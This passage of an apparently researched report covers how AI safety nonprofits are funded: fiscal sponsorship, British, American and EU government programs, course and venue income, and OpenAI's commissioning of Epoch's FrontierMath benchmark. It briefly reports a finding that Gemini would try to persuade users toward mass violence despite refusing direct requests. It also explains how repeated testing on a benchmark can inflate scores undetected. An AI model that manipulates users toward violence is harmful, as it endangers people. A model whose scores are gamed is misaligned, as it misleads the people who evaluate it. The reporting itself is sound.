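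Oxford's rule had also prevented a conflict of interest. When GovAI announced that Dafoe would stay on as a co-leader, a reader asked how a group led partly by a DeepMind employee could study the regulation of AI companies. By the relaunch, Dafoe was president, an advisory role, and Ben Garfinkel led the organization as acting director. As an independent group, GovAI had to write and enforce its own rules on conflicts of interest, and it published a policy under which it took no money from private companies at the time.

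### If the sponsor fails or ends the arrangement

A project with five donors and one sponsor can lose access to all five donations at once. The danger is greatest under Model A, because the project's savings belong to the sponsor. The project could lose some of them if the sponsor gets into financial trouble, for example because another project loses an expensive lawsuit. Under Model C, money already in the project's own account is safer, and the main risk is to donations the sponsor has not yet passed on.

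Bush Foundation's *Fiscal sponsorship information* requires any sponsorship agreement to state that the sponsor keeps complete control over the funds and has no legal duty to spend them on the project. This protects the donor's tax position, but the project then depends on the sponsor's goodwill and on any terms the agreement has for ending the arrangement.

The survey by Petkeviciute and colleagues gives some reason for caution. Of the sponsors that answered, 46% either did not track the full cost of their services or were unsure of it. The sponsored projects together had more ready money than the sponsors, which could tempt a sponsor in difficulty to borrow from its projects. Only 35% gave projects direct access to their financial records. These are signs of weakness, but they don't show how often sponsors collapse, and most of the sponsors are not in AI safety.

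A sponsor is more likely to become unwilling to host a project than to become insolvent. It bears the legal risk of everything its projects do, so it may drop one that becomes too political or complicated. CEA was cautious about the grants it had to process for the Long-Term Future Fund because it faced the same kind of legal risk.

Finding a new sponsor can take time. In the survey, 86% of sponsors had turned projects away during the year, rejecting about one for every two they accepted, mostly because they lacked capacity. Even after finding a new sponsor, a Model A project has to move its staff to a new employer and get the old sponsor to transfer the project's grants.

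Before it signs with a sponsor, a project can limit the damage by asking for a clause that sends its remaining funds and intellectual property to another charity of its choice, with enough notice to move staff. It can also ask donors to pay in installments. If a $1 million grant arrives in four equal parts and the project spends each before the next arrives, the sponsor never holds more than $250,000 of it. Groups that expect to outgrow their sponsor, as Apollo Research did before it became a company, have even more reason to settle these terms early.

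A university is much less likely than a small fiscal sponsor to run out of money, but a group may find a university harder to replace. Several sponsors offer AI safety projects much the same service for a fee of about 7%, whereas FHI's staff could not get the Oxford name anywhere else.

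## Government money: British, American and European programs

Universities often get research money from the state. Since 2023, a few government programs have funded AI safety work specifically, and some are open to independent nonprofits. A government could be an unusually independent donor because its budget doesn't depend on one person's fortune, but several of these programs also include money from foundations or AI companies. They also require far more paperwork than most private donors do.

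| Program | Size | Who can lead a project | Payment per project | Role of private money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (UK) | over £27M | Universities, nonprofits and companies in any country | £50,000 to £1M | AI companies, foundations and investors contribute |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US) | $20M planned | US universities and research nonprofits | up to $1.5M | Open Philanthropy gave $5M |
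| AI Forge (US) | not announced | US universities | about $750,000 to $3M or more | AI companies helped choose the topics |
| AI Office technical assistance (EU) | about €9M | Bidders, alone or in consortia | the contract price | Donors pay for some related work |

### Grants and contracts

A government can pay a nonprofit through a grant or a procurement contract. A grant supports a project that the nonprofit has proposed and that serves some public purpose. Under a contract, the government buys something for its own use, such as a test of an AI model, and usually specifies what it wants before anyone bids.

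According to *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a grant from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) comes with milestones, monitoring and a payment schedule. UK AISI told applicants who asked that the money is neither an unrestricted gift nor a contract.

A research grant usually covers only the project's costs, so the recipient can't build up savings from it. A contractor with a fixed price can keep the difference if the work costs less than expected, but has to absorb the loss if it costs more. The government also tends to own what it buys, whereas a grantee usually keeps its intellectual property. For an American charity, whether the money comes as a grant or a contract also matters for the public support test.

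### Britain's Alignment Project

UK AISI is part of the British government's science and technology department and tests advanced AI models. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. The fund has since grown to over £27 million, or about $36 million.

That is only 9% of what Coefficient gave to AI safety in 2025, by Manifund's figures, but the British money goes to a much narrower field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, the news site's own main funder, had given about $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. By that estimate, the Alignment Project was the bigger funder in this field from the start.

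UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions. UK AISI shortlisted 101 applications and funded 60, or about one in 13 of those submitted. If the whole £27 million went to those 60 projects, the average grant was about £450,000.

One of the winners was LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded to develop a safer kind of AI system. Professors at Yale, MIT and Stanford lead the other two projects that UK AISI described in its announcement, so a small nonprofit has to compete with applicants like these.

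Bengio also sits on the fund's advisory board, as does Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research. The advisers guide the fund's research focus, while separate panels assess applications, and UK AISI says it considers conflicts of interest from the first review. There is no sign that Bengio's position helped LawZero. But AI safety is such a small field that even a government takes advice from people whose organizations may want its money.

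A registered nonprofit in any country can apply, and the institute may match independent researchers with a host organization. Proposals can cover governance or policy if they fit the research priorities. But the lead applicant must have an employment contract with the host for the whole project, which rules out most PhD students.

British subsidy law treats an organization that sells goods or services in a competitive market as an enterprise, and an enterprise may be ineligible if it has received more than £315,000 in certain grants over three fiscal years. The limit generally doesn't apply to nonprofits, but a nonprofit that sells evaluations to AI companies might have to show that it isn't an enterprise. Earning income this way could therefore complicate its efforts to get government funding.

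### Two American programs

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a US agency that funds academic research, ran an earlier program open to some nonprofits. NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) offered $20 million over two years for research on guaranteeing the safety of systems that use machine learning. A project could receive up to $800,000 over three years, or up to $1.5 million over four if it included experiments on a real system. Independent US research laboratories could apply alongside universities.

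Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million for the program, a quarter of the planned total. NSF later announced awards worth $10.9 million. The last deadline for proposals was in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the call.

AI Forge, a newer program, is less open to nonprofits. NSF runs it with DARPA, the US military's research agency, and with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) lists three subjects: making AI systems' behavior understandable, keeping them under control, and making them resistant to attack. All three are familiar to AI safety groups, and Redwood specializes in control. But university-led teams will do the research, and only American universities could respond to the June 2026 call.

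That call asked universities to describe their abilities within three weeks, and offered no money. *DARPA and NSF Launch AI Forge Initiative*, a summary by the consultancy EverGlade, gives expected funding of about $750,000 to $3 million or more for projects lasting up to a year. Riverside Research, a nonprofit, handles the solicitations, and a governing council will choose the winners after teams pitch in person. GovSignals, which hosts the program's website, lists 129 participating institutions but no active projects.

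A nonprofit might be able to join a university's team. It would then depend on the university to win the money and pass on the nonprofit's share, and would have little say over a project it didn't lead.

### The EU AI Office buys help

The European Commission's AI Office enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and needs outside experts to help it use them.

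In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance to its AI Office, divided into six lots. Most lots cover a single danger, such as cyberattacks or harmful manipulation. The contractors help the Office work out how a model might cause that harm and how to test for it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has a contract with the Office.

Other AI safety nonprofits have worked on manipulation for the AI Office, which has a small staff and so has reason to want their help. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes evaluations that FAR.AI was developing for the Office's consortium on the subject, and a six-month task force at Apart Research. FAR.AI had already found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused the same request when made directly. After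 FAR.AI told Google, Google cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

Unlike a British grant, the Commission's usual service contract gives the EU ownership of the results and makes payment depend on its approval of the work. A nonprofit that wants to publish its tests or reuse them for another client should check before bidding that the contract allows it. A small group can avoid some of the administration by bidding as part of a consortium, because the lead partner deals with the Commission.

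### From application to cash

The Alignment Project kept its first stage short. Applicants had six weeks to write at most 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would deliver and 200 on the budget. Only the 101 shortlisted applicants had to prepare a full proposal, over about four weeks and with help from a researcher at UK AISI. Their chance of funding was about 59%, so few groups wrote a long application without getting a grant.

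Decisions took longer than planned. Applications opened on July 30, 2025, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* promised decisions by November 19. The government announced the awards on February 20, 2026, nearly seven months after the call opened. Some grantees may have heard earlier. Even so, a group about to run out of money could not have waited. Manifund, by contrast, can get a regrantor's money to a project in under a week.

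In March 2025, UK AISI opened the Challenge Fund, a smaller program meant to be faster. UK AISI's *Grants* lists awards of £50,000 to £200,000 per project and a timetable of about eight to ten weeks from application to decision.

Both British programs pay monthly in arrears, so the grantee spends its own money first and claims it back. UK AISI had previously planned to pay some grantees only when they finished, but changed the plan after potential applicants complained. Monthly payment is much better, but grantees still need savings. A £450,000 project lasting a year costs £37,500 a month. If each payment arrives a month after the grantee claims it, the grantee has to cover up to two months of spending, or £75,000. Lightcone had less than a month's money at the end of 2025, and would have needed a loan or an advance to start such a project. UK AISI will consider one advance payment, but only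 in exceptional circumstances.

The accounting is also stricter than most private donors require. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* covers staff pay only for time backed by a full audit trail, so staff who split their week between projects need timesheets. The grant can cover computing, travel and some equipment, but not lobbying, fundraising, setting up a new organization, or a reserve for unexpected costs. If a project runs over budget, the grantee will probably have to find the extra money elsewhere.

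A grantee can claim overhead equal to 20% of its labor costs without further evidence, so a project with £300,000 in labor costs would get £60,000. If the group's real overhead for the project is £90,000, it can claim that instead, but it has to show its calculations and persuade UK AISI that the figure is appropriate. Many small groups will take the 20% and let other donors make up the difference.

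American federal grants have their own version of these rules:

- **Registration.** A nonprofit must register in SAM.gov, the government's database of organizations it does business with, and renew the registration every year. This can take weeks, so it is best done before a suitable call appears.
- **Overhead.** An organization without a negotiated rate can claim 15% of most direct costs. On an $800,000 award, that comes to at most about $104,000.
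- **Audit.** An organization that spends $1 million or more of federal money in a year needs a special audit of that spending. An $800,000 grant over three years would not trigger it, but a $3 million project lasting one year would.

The last two thresholds rose in October 2024, from 10% and $750,000, which made small grants somewhat more attractive.

NSF's limit on salaries is a bigger problem for nonprofits. NSF normally pays senior researchers for no more than two months of work a year across all its grants. Universities pay their professors for the rest of the year, but a researcher at an independent nonprofit has no such employer, so donors would have to cover the other ten months unless NSF approved an exception. UK AISI's published rules contain no similar limit, which makes its grants more useful for paying a nonprofit's core staff.

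Project timelines also make hiring difficult. UK AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, and six to 24 months for the Alignment Project in general. Several applicants pointed out that they could hardly recruit someone in the two weeks between signing the agreement and starting work, and UK AISI agreed to allow time for hiring. But a six-month grant is a weak basis for offering anyone a permanent job, and another grant may not follow.

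### When the priorities change

The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) said that a second round of the Alignment Project would open that summer. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that applications are closed and that a similar program is unlikely in 2026. The institute expects to run more academic grant programs, but it gives no reason for the change and does not say whether nonprofits will be eligible. A group that had counted on a second grant would have had to replace hundreds of thousands of pounds at short notice.

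Founders Pledge believes that political support for UK AISI has weakened under the current government. It gave $100,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, for polling and media work to defend the country's AI safety institutions. Founders Pledge had some reason to stress the danger because it was explaining its own grant, but the missing second round fits its account.

In the United States, the government has gone further and canceled grants that researchers were already spending. NSF ended more than a thousand in 2025, many of them on diversity or misinformation, saying they no longer matched its priorities. Courts ordered the government to restore some of them. An executive order that August gave political appointees a larger role in approving grants and told agencies to make grants easier to terminate.

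AI safety was not a main target of these cuts, and the administration supports some of it. Its AI Action Plan, which DARPA (2026) quotes, called for the program that became AI Forge. This support covers technical work that makes AI more dependable for the military and intelligence agencies. A nonprofit that wants to slow AI development would be unwise to expect the same treatment.

Priorities can also shift within technical research. The NSF's 2023 program excluded work on securing AI systems against attackers, but it is one of AI Forge's three subjects. The agencies plan to revisit AI Forge's list of challenges every six months. An established university can usually move people between topics, but a nonprofit with one research agenda may find that these programs no longer fund its work.

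Private donors also change their minds, sometimes partway through a grant. Manifund reports that in October 2026 SFF withdrew the unpaid part of its support for a researcher, John Wentworth, over public statements it found objectionable. The main difference is scale, since a change of government can affect all of an agency's grantees at once, for reasons unrelated to their work.

### Can a grantee criticize the government?

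The Alignment Project forbids grantees to spend the grant on attempts to influence government or legislation, but it does not forbid them to criticize ministers or UK AISI. A nonprofit with a policy team could still pay for that team with other donations if its records kept the grant and the donations separate. Such a grant would have paid for very little at a group like the Center for AI Policy, whose main work was lobbying Congress.

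The rules on publication are less clear. UK AISI told applicants that any restrictions would depend on the project and on which coalition member was funding it, and that grantees who were unsure should ask before releasing results. It also said its funding agreement was typically not negotiable. Most alignment research contains nothing a government would want to hide, but a nonprofit whose reputation depends on publishing everything should get a clear answer before it signs. Grantees own their intellectual property, but the Alignment Project receives a free license to use it.

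The subtler risk is that a grantee holds back criticism of its funder. Staff at a UK AISI grantee speak to one of the institute's researchers about once a month, and they may hope for another grant. This matters more for a group that judges how well governments oversee AI than for one that studies the mathematics of machine learning, which has little occasion to criticize UK AISI. Similarly, a group that designs tests for the AI Office would find it awkward to argue that the Office tests models badly. There is no public evidence that grantees have softened their criticism for this reason, but such evidence would be hard to find.

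Winning a public competition can also make a group more credible to politicians who distrust its private donors. These competitions can attract other funders too. When OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, it cited UK AISI's experience and the large pool of proposals that experts had already reviewed. Contact with officials also helps, because a nonprofit's tests matter more if a regulator uses them.

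Government money is also more likely to add to the field's total funding, because the British treasury would probably have spent it on something else.

### How public is public money?

This last argument holds only for the money that comes from taxpayers. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* values the company's contribution at about £5.6 million, or 21% of the Alignment Project's £27 million. The other private backers, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and AISTOF, have not published their shares, so the taxpayers' share could be anything up to 79%.

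Coefficient is not among the British fund's named backers, so a grant from the fund diversifies the income of a nonprofit that depends on Coefficient. FAR.AI would gain less diversification, because Schmidt Sciences, which backs the fund, already supports it. The decision is harder for a group that wants to be independent of AI developers, because three of the largest AI companies help finance the fund.

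OpenAI says its money has no influence on who gets selected. That is believable for the first round, because it joined after the experts had reviewed the proposals, and its contribution let UK AISI fund more of them. But the rules allow each funder to score applications by its own criteria, and Anthropic was a member from the start. Since the funding agreement is between the grantee and its funder or funders, a group that refuses developers' money can at least ask who will pay before it accepts a grant.

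The NSF program raises the same problem with a different donor, Open Philanthropy, which paid for a quarter of it. A nonprofit that got half its income from Open Philanthropy and half from the program would seem to depend on Open Philanthropy for 50% of its income. Counting Open Philanthropy's share of the program, the figure would be 62.5%.

The nonprofit would still have gained new judges, because NSF ran the review. NSF also barred employees of Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures from taking part in proposals or writing letters of support. As with regranting, though, the money came partly from the usual source.

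AI Forge gives companies influence over the research agenda. Eight leading AI developers attended the January 2026 workshop that helped define its research challenges, and companies will join universities and officials in the forum that funds and manages the projects. Participants are expected to share the resulting intellectual property, preferably as open source. This arrangement could help researchers who need access to the most capable models, but it is less useful to anyone who wants to investigate those companies.

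In Europe, private donors have helped fund nonprofits' work for government. Founders Pledge and its members gave FAR.AI $500,000 and Apart $200,000 for their evaluations for the AI Office, because the two nonprofits needed funds before the August deadline. This may be an excellent use of the donors' $700,000 if it helps a regulator enforce the law, but it also means that working for a government has given the nonprofits another reason to ask donors for money.

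## Selling courses and venue space: BlueDot, CFAR and Lighthaven

A nonprofit can also sell services to customers other than governments and AI developers. BlueDot Impact teaches online courses on AI safety, CFAR runs workshops on reasoning, and Lightcone rents out its Berkeley venue, Lighthaven. BlueDot now charges nothing, CFAR hopes to break even, and Lighthaven earned $3.2 million in 2025 but cost more than that to run.

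### BlueDot gives its courses away

BlueDot began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge. BlueDot Impact's *Applications open for AGI Safety Fundamentals*, for a course starting in February 2023, mentioned no fee. By 2024 BlueDot was inviting participants to pay whatever they felt a course had been worth after finishing it. Two pages on its AI Safety Fundamentals website, *AI Governance Course* and *AI Alignment Fast-Track*, put the cost at roughly £600 per participant. This is probably an average, since the governance course lasted 12 weeks and the Fast-Track five days.

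Both pages also described BlueDot as "entirely philanthropically funded", so the voluntary payments probably brought in very little. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* now lists the price of its main introductory course as "Free". BlueDot advertises no separate rate for employers, although its students have included technical staff at OpenAI and Anthropic.

In early 2025, BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Course Ambassador* offered former participants £15 an hour to recruit students for its courses, plus £100 for each recruit who finished one.

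Donors make this possible. Good Ventures lists the three-year, $25.6 million grant as general support, so BlueDot can spend about $8.5 million a year as it chooses. BlueDot had raised $71 million by September 2026, according to BlueDot Impact's *About us*, and this grant accounts for 36% of that. Coefficient had also supported BlueDot in 2024.

Fees could not have replaced the grant. BlueDot trained 3,500 people in 2024. If all of them had paid £600, it would have earned £2.1 million (about $2.8 million), a third of what the grant provides in a year. Many of them would not have enrolled at that price.

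BlueDot Impact's 2024 appeal for $5 million treated donors more like customers. The *Case for support 2024–2026* offered them one run of a course, with places for 400 students, for $200,000 to $400,000. A donor would therefore pay $500 to $1,000 for each student to attend.

### Would a fee be worth it?

Suppose a course costs BlueDot £600 per person to run, and 100 people would take it for free but only 80 would pay a £600 fee. Charging the fee would bring in £48,000 and save £12,000 on the 20 people who don't enrol, leaving BlueDot £60,000 better off.

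But it would also lose some future AI safety workers. BlueDot found that 5% of the participants in its January 2022 alignment course were working on AI safety when they started, and 37% were two years later. At that rate, about six of the 20 missing students would have moved into the field, so BlueDot would save about £9,400 for each worker lost. A funder who values a new AI safety worker at more than that should want the course to stay free.

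Many people apply to the course because they already want to switch careers, so it doesn't cause every career change that follows. If it causes a third of them, the saving rises to about £28,000 per lost worker, and a fee looks more reasonable.

A fee might also deter mainly the people who would have dropped out. BlueDot instead screens for commitment by choosing among applicants and, on the Fast-Track, by giving certificates only to those who attended every discussion and finished the exercises. This selects for effort rather than income. But BlueDot learns less about demand than it would by charging, because people sign up for free courses they would never pay for.

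In its appeal, BlueDot said it wanted to train influential decision-makers who couldn't otherwise afford the training. That is a good reason to give free places to students and junior officials, but a weaker reason to give them to engineers at AI companies. A sliding scale would let BlueDot charge the engineers and not the students. It would also make AI companies' staff, or the companies themselves, some of its best customers.

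### CFAR's sliding scale

CFAR charged $3,900 for its workshops from 2012 to 2020, then stopped running them for about five years. It resumed them in November 2025 at $2,000 to $5,000, depending on income. CFAR now charges $1,900 to people who are under 25 or earn less than $75,000, and up to $4,900 to those who earn more than $175,000. The price includes meals and shared lodging for four and a half days, and some scholarships are available. Even the top price is lower than the 2012 price adjusted for inflation, which is roughly $5,500 today.

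A CFAR workshop has about 25 participants, with a median age of 25, so nearly half may qualify for the lowest price. If half paid $1,900 and half paid $4,900, a workshop would bring in $85,000, less any scholarships and refunds. CFAR held workshops in November 2025 and January 2026 and scheduled another for the end of September. At that rate, the three would bring in about $255,000 before the cost of room, board and staff.

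When CFAR announced its new workshops, it expected fees to cover the cost of running them and "a little bit" of its standing costs. In its FAQ, however, it says that fees pay for the workshop and about half of its operating expenses, with donations and grants covering the rest. At the end of 2025, CFAR told donors that it did not yet have a proven plan for becoming financially sustainable.

The statements can all be true if fixed costs are small. CFAR used to employ most of its instructors full-time, but now they all work very part-time for hourly pay. This saves donors money. It also makes it easier for staff to consider closing CFAR, because few of them depend on it for a living.

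The old CFAR depended on AI safety donors even though it charged fees. Most of its donations came from people worried about AI, who often gave because CFAR recruited for MIRI, and a significant part of its workshop revenue came from effective altruists. If effective altruists had lost interest in CFAR, both its donations and its workshop revenue would have fallen.

CFAR's mission drew attention away from some of its paying customers. Anna Salamon, who wrote the year-end appeal, admitted that she had focused most on guests who might work on AI safety or give money to CFAR or other effective altruist groups, although the other guests had bought the same workshop. Charities that earn income can also have the opposite problem, with paying customers drawing staff away from the mission.

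A former employee went further in a comment on the 2025 announcement, warning that some staff had put their own agendas ahead of participants' interests, often without saying so. The commenter thought this had not been a problem for at least 95% of participants, and gave too few details for readers to check the claim. Salamon believed the November workshop had avoided the problem.

### A month at Inkhaven

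In November 2025, 41 writers paid $2,000 to $4,000 each to stay at Lighthaven and publish a blog post every day as part of Lightcone's Inkhaven residency. About half needed financial aid. Oliver Habryka estimated that Lightcone still lost around $50,000 on Inkhaven, even with these fees and about $75,000 from sponsors. The table gives the figures this estimate implies.

| | If residents averaged $2,000 | If residents averaged $4,000 |
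|---|---|---|
| Fees from 41 residents | $82,000 | $164,000 |
| Sponsorship | $75,000 | $75,000 |
| Total income | $157,000 | $239,000 |
| Net cost to Lightcone | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Implied full cost | $207,000 | $289,000 |

Sponsors therefore supplied between 31% and 48% of the income. Without them, each resident would have had to pay about $1,800 more, and half of them already needed help paying.

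Most of the $50,000 is rent that Lightcone could have earned from other events, so the figure depends on how many it could have booked. Lighthaven's revenue averaged about $267,000 a month in 2025. Inkhaven probably made money if the venue would otherwise have stood nearly empty, but it may have cost Lightcone more than $50,000 if the venue could have been filled as usual.

Lightcone also got LessWrong posts that it would otherwise have had to pay for or do without. Inkhaven residents wrote 212 of the site's 748 posts that month, and readers rated them higher on average than the rest. The $50,000 comes to about $240 per Inkhaven post.

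LessOnline, Lightcone's annual conference for bloggers, did better. It barely broke even in 2024, but in 2025 it drew more than 600 people and made a profit of $50,000 to $100,000, with about half as much work from Lightcone's core team. That profit would have paid for less than three weeks of LessWrong and Lightcone's other donor-funded projects.

### Lighthaven's accounts

Lighthaven cost about $3.6 million in 2025, including $1 million in mortgage interest. Its revenue fell $400,000 short of that, and donors covered the difference. Donors also paid the previous year's overdue interest, which brought their total for the year to about $1.4 million.

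Without the mortgage, Lighthaven would have made a profit of about $600,000. Its costs also include around $300,000 in property tax, which Lightcone may get back if it wins an exemption. With that refund, the venue would have nearly broken even, including the mortgage.

Earned income covered about half of Lightcone's spending in 2025, roughly $3.2 million of $6.3 million. Lighthaven used up all of its revenue, however, and LessWrong and the other projects still needed about $1.7 million from donors. For a nonprofit that sells things, profit from sales is a better measure of diversification than revenue.

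Lightcone could charge more. For many clients it has already worked with, it has set prices in three steps:

1. The client states the most it would pay for Lighthaven rather than use its next-best option.
2. Lightcone estimates the extra cost of hosting the event.
3. The client pays the amount halfway between the two.

On average, clients value their events at about twice the extra cost of hosting them. An event that cost Lighthaven $100,000 to host would be worth $200,000 to the client, who would pay $150,000. If all bookings followed this pattern, Lighthaven would have about $1.07 million of its $3.2 million in revenue left after the cost of hosting. That would just cover the interest, leaving nothing for property tax and other fixed costs.

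When Lightcone was close to running out of money in late 2024, a reader suggested charging regular clients nearly the most they would pay. On the same assumptions, this would have brought in about $4.3 million in 2025, enough to cover all of Lighthaven's costs. But clients who knew that prices were set this way would have good reason to understate what the venue was worth to them. Many clients are charities whose work Lightcone wants to succeed, and higher rent would leave them less to spend on that work.

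### The customer that was leaving

The MATS research training program paid Lighthaven about $1.2 million in 2025, 38% of the venue's revenue. MATS had booked the venue for a total of five months, and was moving its next summer program to its own space.

Losing a customer does less damage than losing a donor who gives the same amount, because the organization no longer has to pay to serve the customer. If MATS paid the usual markup, hosting it cost Lighthaven about $800,000, so losing it would leave $400,000 less for fixed costs. The loss may be smaller, since MATS paid less per day than almost any other client.

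Habryka expected revenue to rise by $100,000 to $200,000 in 2026 despite MATS's departure, though he had earlier hoped for more. If MATS booked nothing that year, other clients would have to spend about two thirds more than in 2025 to meet that forecast. He thought the departure would increase revenue in the long run, but that Lightcone could not replace all the bookings within a year.

Many of Lighthaven's possible customers depend on the same donors. According to Manifund, Coefficient invites applications from training and mentorship programs, events and coworking spaces. Kairos, which supports newcomers to AI safety, raised $50 million from Coefficient for two years and began hiring for its events team. Groups like this need places to meet and can pay for them out of their grants.

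Lightcone can therefore earn some of Coefficient's money even though Good Ventures stopped funding it. This gives Lightcone some independence, because a client only has to like the venue, not approve of the whole organization as a grantmaker would. But Lighthaven could lose several clients at once if Coefficient cut its support for training programs. It is unclear how much of Lighthaven's revenue comes from Coefficient's grantees.

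### When the IRS taxes the income

American charities owe corporate income tax, currently 21%, on profits from a business that they run regularly and that isn't substantially related to their charitable purpose. They owe it even if they spend the profits on charity. An AI safety course would normally count as related for a charity like BlueDot, so the course fees would be tax-free.

When a charity rents out a venue, the rent for space alone is usually exempt from tax. But it can be taxed if the charity also provides hotel-like services or still owes money on the building. Lighthaven has a mortgage and helps to run many of its events. The mortgage doesn't matter if at least 85% of the building's use furthers the charity's purpose, so an AI safety conference is safer for tax purposes than a corporate party. A venue that loses money may owe no tax anyway, because only profits are taxed.

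Under the public support test for charities that sell things, a $4,900 CFAR fee would count in full because it is below the $5,000 limit. If Lightcone used that test and its bookings counted as mission-related sales, only about $63,000 of MATS's $1.2 million would count as public support.

### Why fees stay small

Lighthaven and CFAR together earned about $3.3 million from customers in 2025, and BlueDot earned little or nothing. By comparison, Manifund counted about $566 million in AI safety funding that year. Other nonprofits have earned income too, but they would need to sell a great deal for the total to be significant next to that funding.

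Advertising would not help much. Habryka calculated that LessWrong's 20 million page views a year would bring in about $40,000 at typical rates, while the site costs over $1 million to run. The site may be worth far more than that to its readers, but advertisers pay only for their attention.

Selling to other nonprofits often brings in little money. Lightcone built the website for *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the rapid development of superintelligent AI, for about $100,000. The fee did not cover its staff's salaries, but the scenario's authors were also short of money. Lightcone also acts as fiscal sponsor for several projects without charging them. Those projects received around $1 million in donations in 2025, on which a typical sponsor would have charged $60,000 to $120,000 in fees.

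## Epoch AI and benchmarks paid for by an AI developer

AI developers can pay far more than bloggers or other nonprofits. Epoch AI has done paid work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. Its best-known commission is FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. OpenAI paid for it, but the public did not learn this until six weeks after the launch.

### What OpenAI bought

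A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for comparing AI models. FrontierMath's problems are original, and Epoch published only a few of them to keep the answers out of models' training data. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

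The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot. Epoch then approached several possible funders for the full version and made a deal with OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the terms:

- OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned. It could see all the problems, and the solutions to all but 50 that Epoch would hold out.
- Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.
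- Epoch also needed permission to reveal publicly that OpenAI was involved.

Neither Epoch nor OpenAI has published the price of the benchmark. A LessWrong reader used Epoch's job advertisements to estimate that it cost $400,000 to $2 million to make, but assumed about 1,000 problems, over three times as many as OpenAI ordered. With 300 problems, the reader's cheapest scenario would cost about $190,000, though that covers only a project lead and the lowest rate per problem.

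### Who knew, and when

Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024. It had asked to disclose OpenAI's funding but did not yet have permission, and the first four versions of the paper did not mention OpenAI. On December 20, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25% of the problems. Earlier models had solved about 2%. Epoch got permission just before this announcement and added a line to the paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them. It confirmed those details in January 2025, after a critic raised the issue on LessWrong.

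Many of the mathematicians had not known that an AI company was paying for the benchmark. To prevent leaks, they had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided discussing the problems by email, while the company was receiving both the problems and their solutions. The contract allowed Epoch to tell them about the funding as long as it did not name the company. Epoch AI later acknowledged in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that it had told only those who asked.

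Some contributors would probably have refused to work for OpenAI. Others might have wanted more money, since people often accept lower pay from a nonprofit funded by donations than from a large company. The secrecy may therefore have saved OpenAI money, whether or not anyone intended it to.

Tamay Besiroglu, an Epoch co-founder, apologized in the LessWrong discussion and wrote that Epoch should have refused any deal that kept information from contributors. Besiroglu added that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. Several readers wanted that promise in writing. One of the contributing mathematicians doubted that this would help much, because outsiders could hardly check whether OpenAI kept its word and a company can train on test problems without noticing.

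### Did OpenAI have an unfair advantage?

A company can benefit from a benchmark without training on it. If it has the problems and answers, it can test hundreds of small experimental models and keep the changes that raise the score. A rival that has to ask Epoch to run the test gets one score per finished model, which is much less useful for research. This use of the benchmark also worried people who think AI is advancing too fast. They had expected FrontierMath to serve as a public warning about progress, and feared it would speed progress up instead.

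An OpenAI researcher said that the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3. This is plausible, because OpenAI had the problems for a few months at most before it announced o3. It had much longer to use them on later models.

Epoch could not check o3's score at the time. Its lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the result but would not vouch for it until Epoch had finished the set of 50 held-out problems. Besiroglu's apology had given the impression that this set already existed.

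Even a finished holdout set can detect only large distortions. If a model can solve 25% of such problems, its score on 50 of them will fall between about 13% and 37% in 19 cases out of 20. If a developer raised its score on the other problems by five points through repeated testing, the increase would almost certainly go undetected.

Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reported that Epoch tested o3 itself in April 2025 and published a lower score than OpenAI had announced. The difference doesn't prove that OpenAI had cheated, because a company may test a different version of a model or give it more computing time. It is better evidence that Epoch was willing to publish a result that embarrassed OpenAI, even while working on a second commission from the company.

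### What Epoch changed

In June 2025 Epoch promised to keep ownership of its future benchmarks, give AI companies equal access to them, and tell contributors and the public from the start who was funding each one. OpenAI's second commission, a set of 50 research-level problems called Tier 4, stayed under the old ownership terms, but Epoch held out 20 of the 50, a much larger fraction than before.

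The new policy applied to FrontierMath: Open Problems, which Epoch launched in full in July 2026. It consists of problems that mathematicians have failed to solve, each with a program, called a verifier, that checks proposed solutions. The foundation Schmidt Sciences supported the pilot, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* discloses in its first line. Epoch alone owns the benchmark, and it sells verifier access to anyone. OpenAI was the only buyer at launch, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*.

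These terms are much better. No one can leak the answers to unsolved problems, and OpenAI's rivals can buy the same access. Equal access still favors companies willing to pay, and a program that grades answers automatically could help train a model as well as test it.

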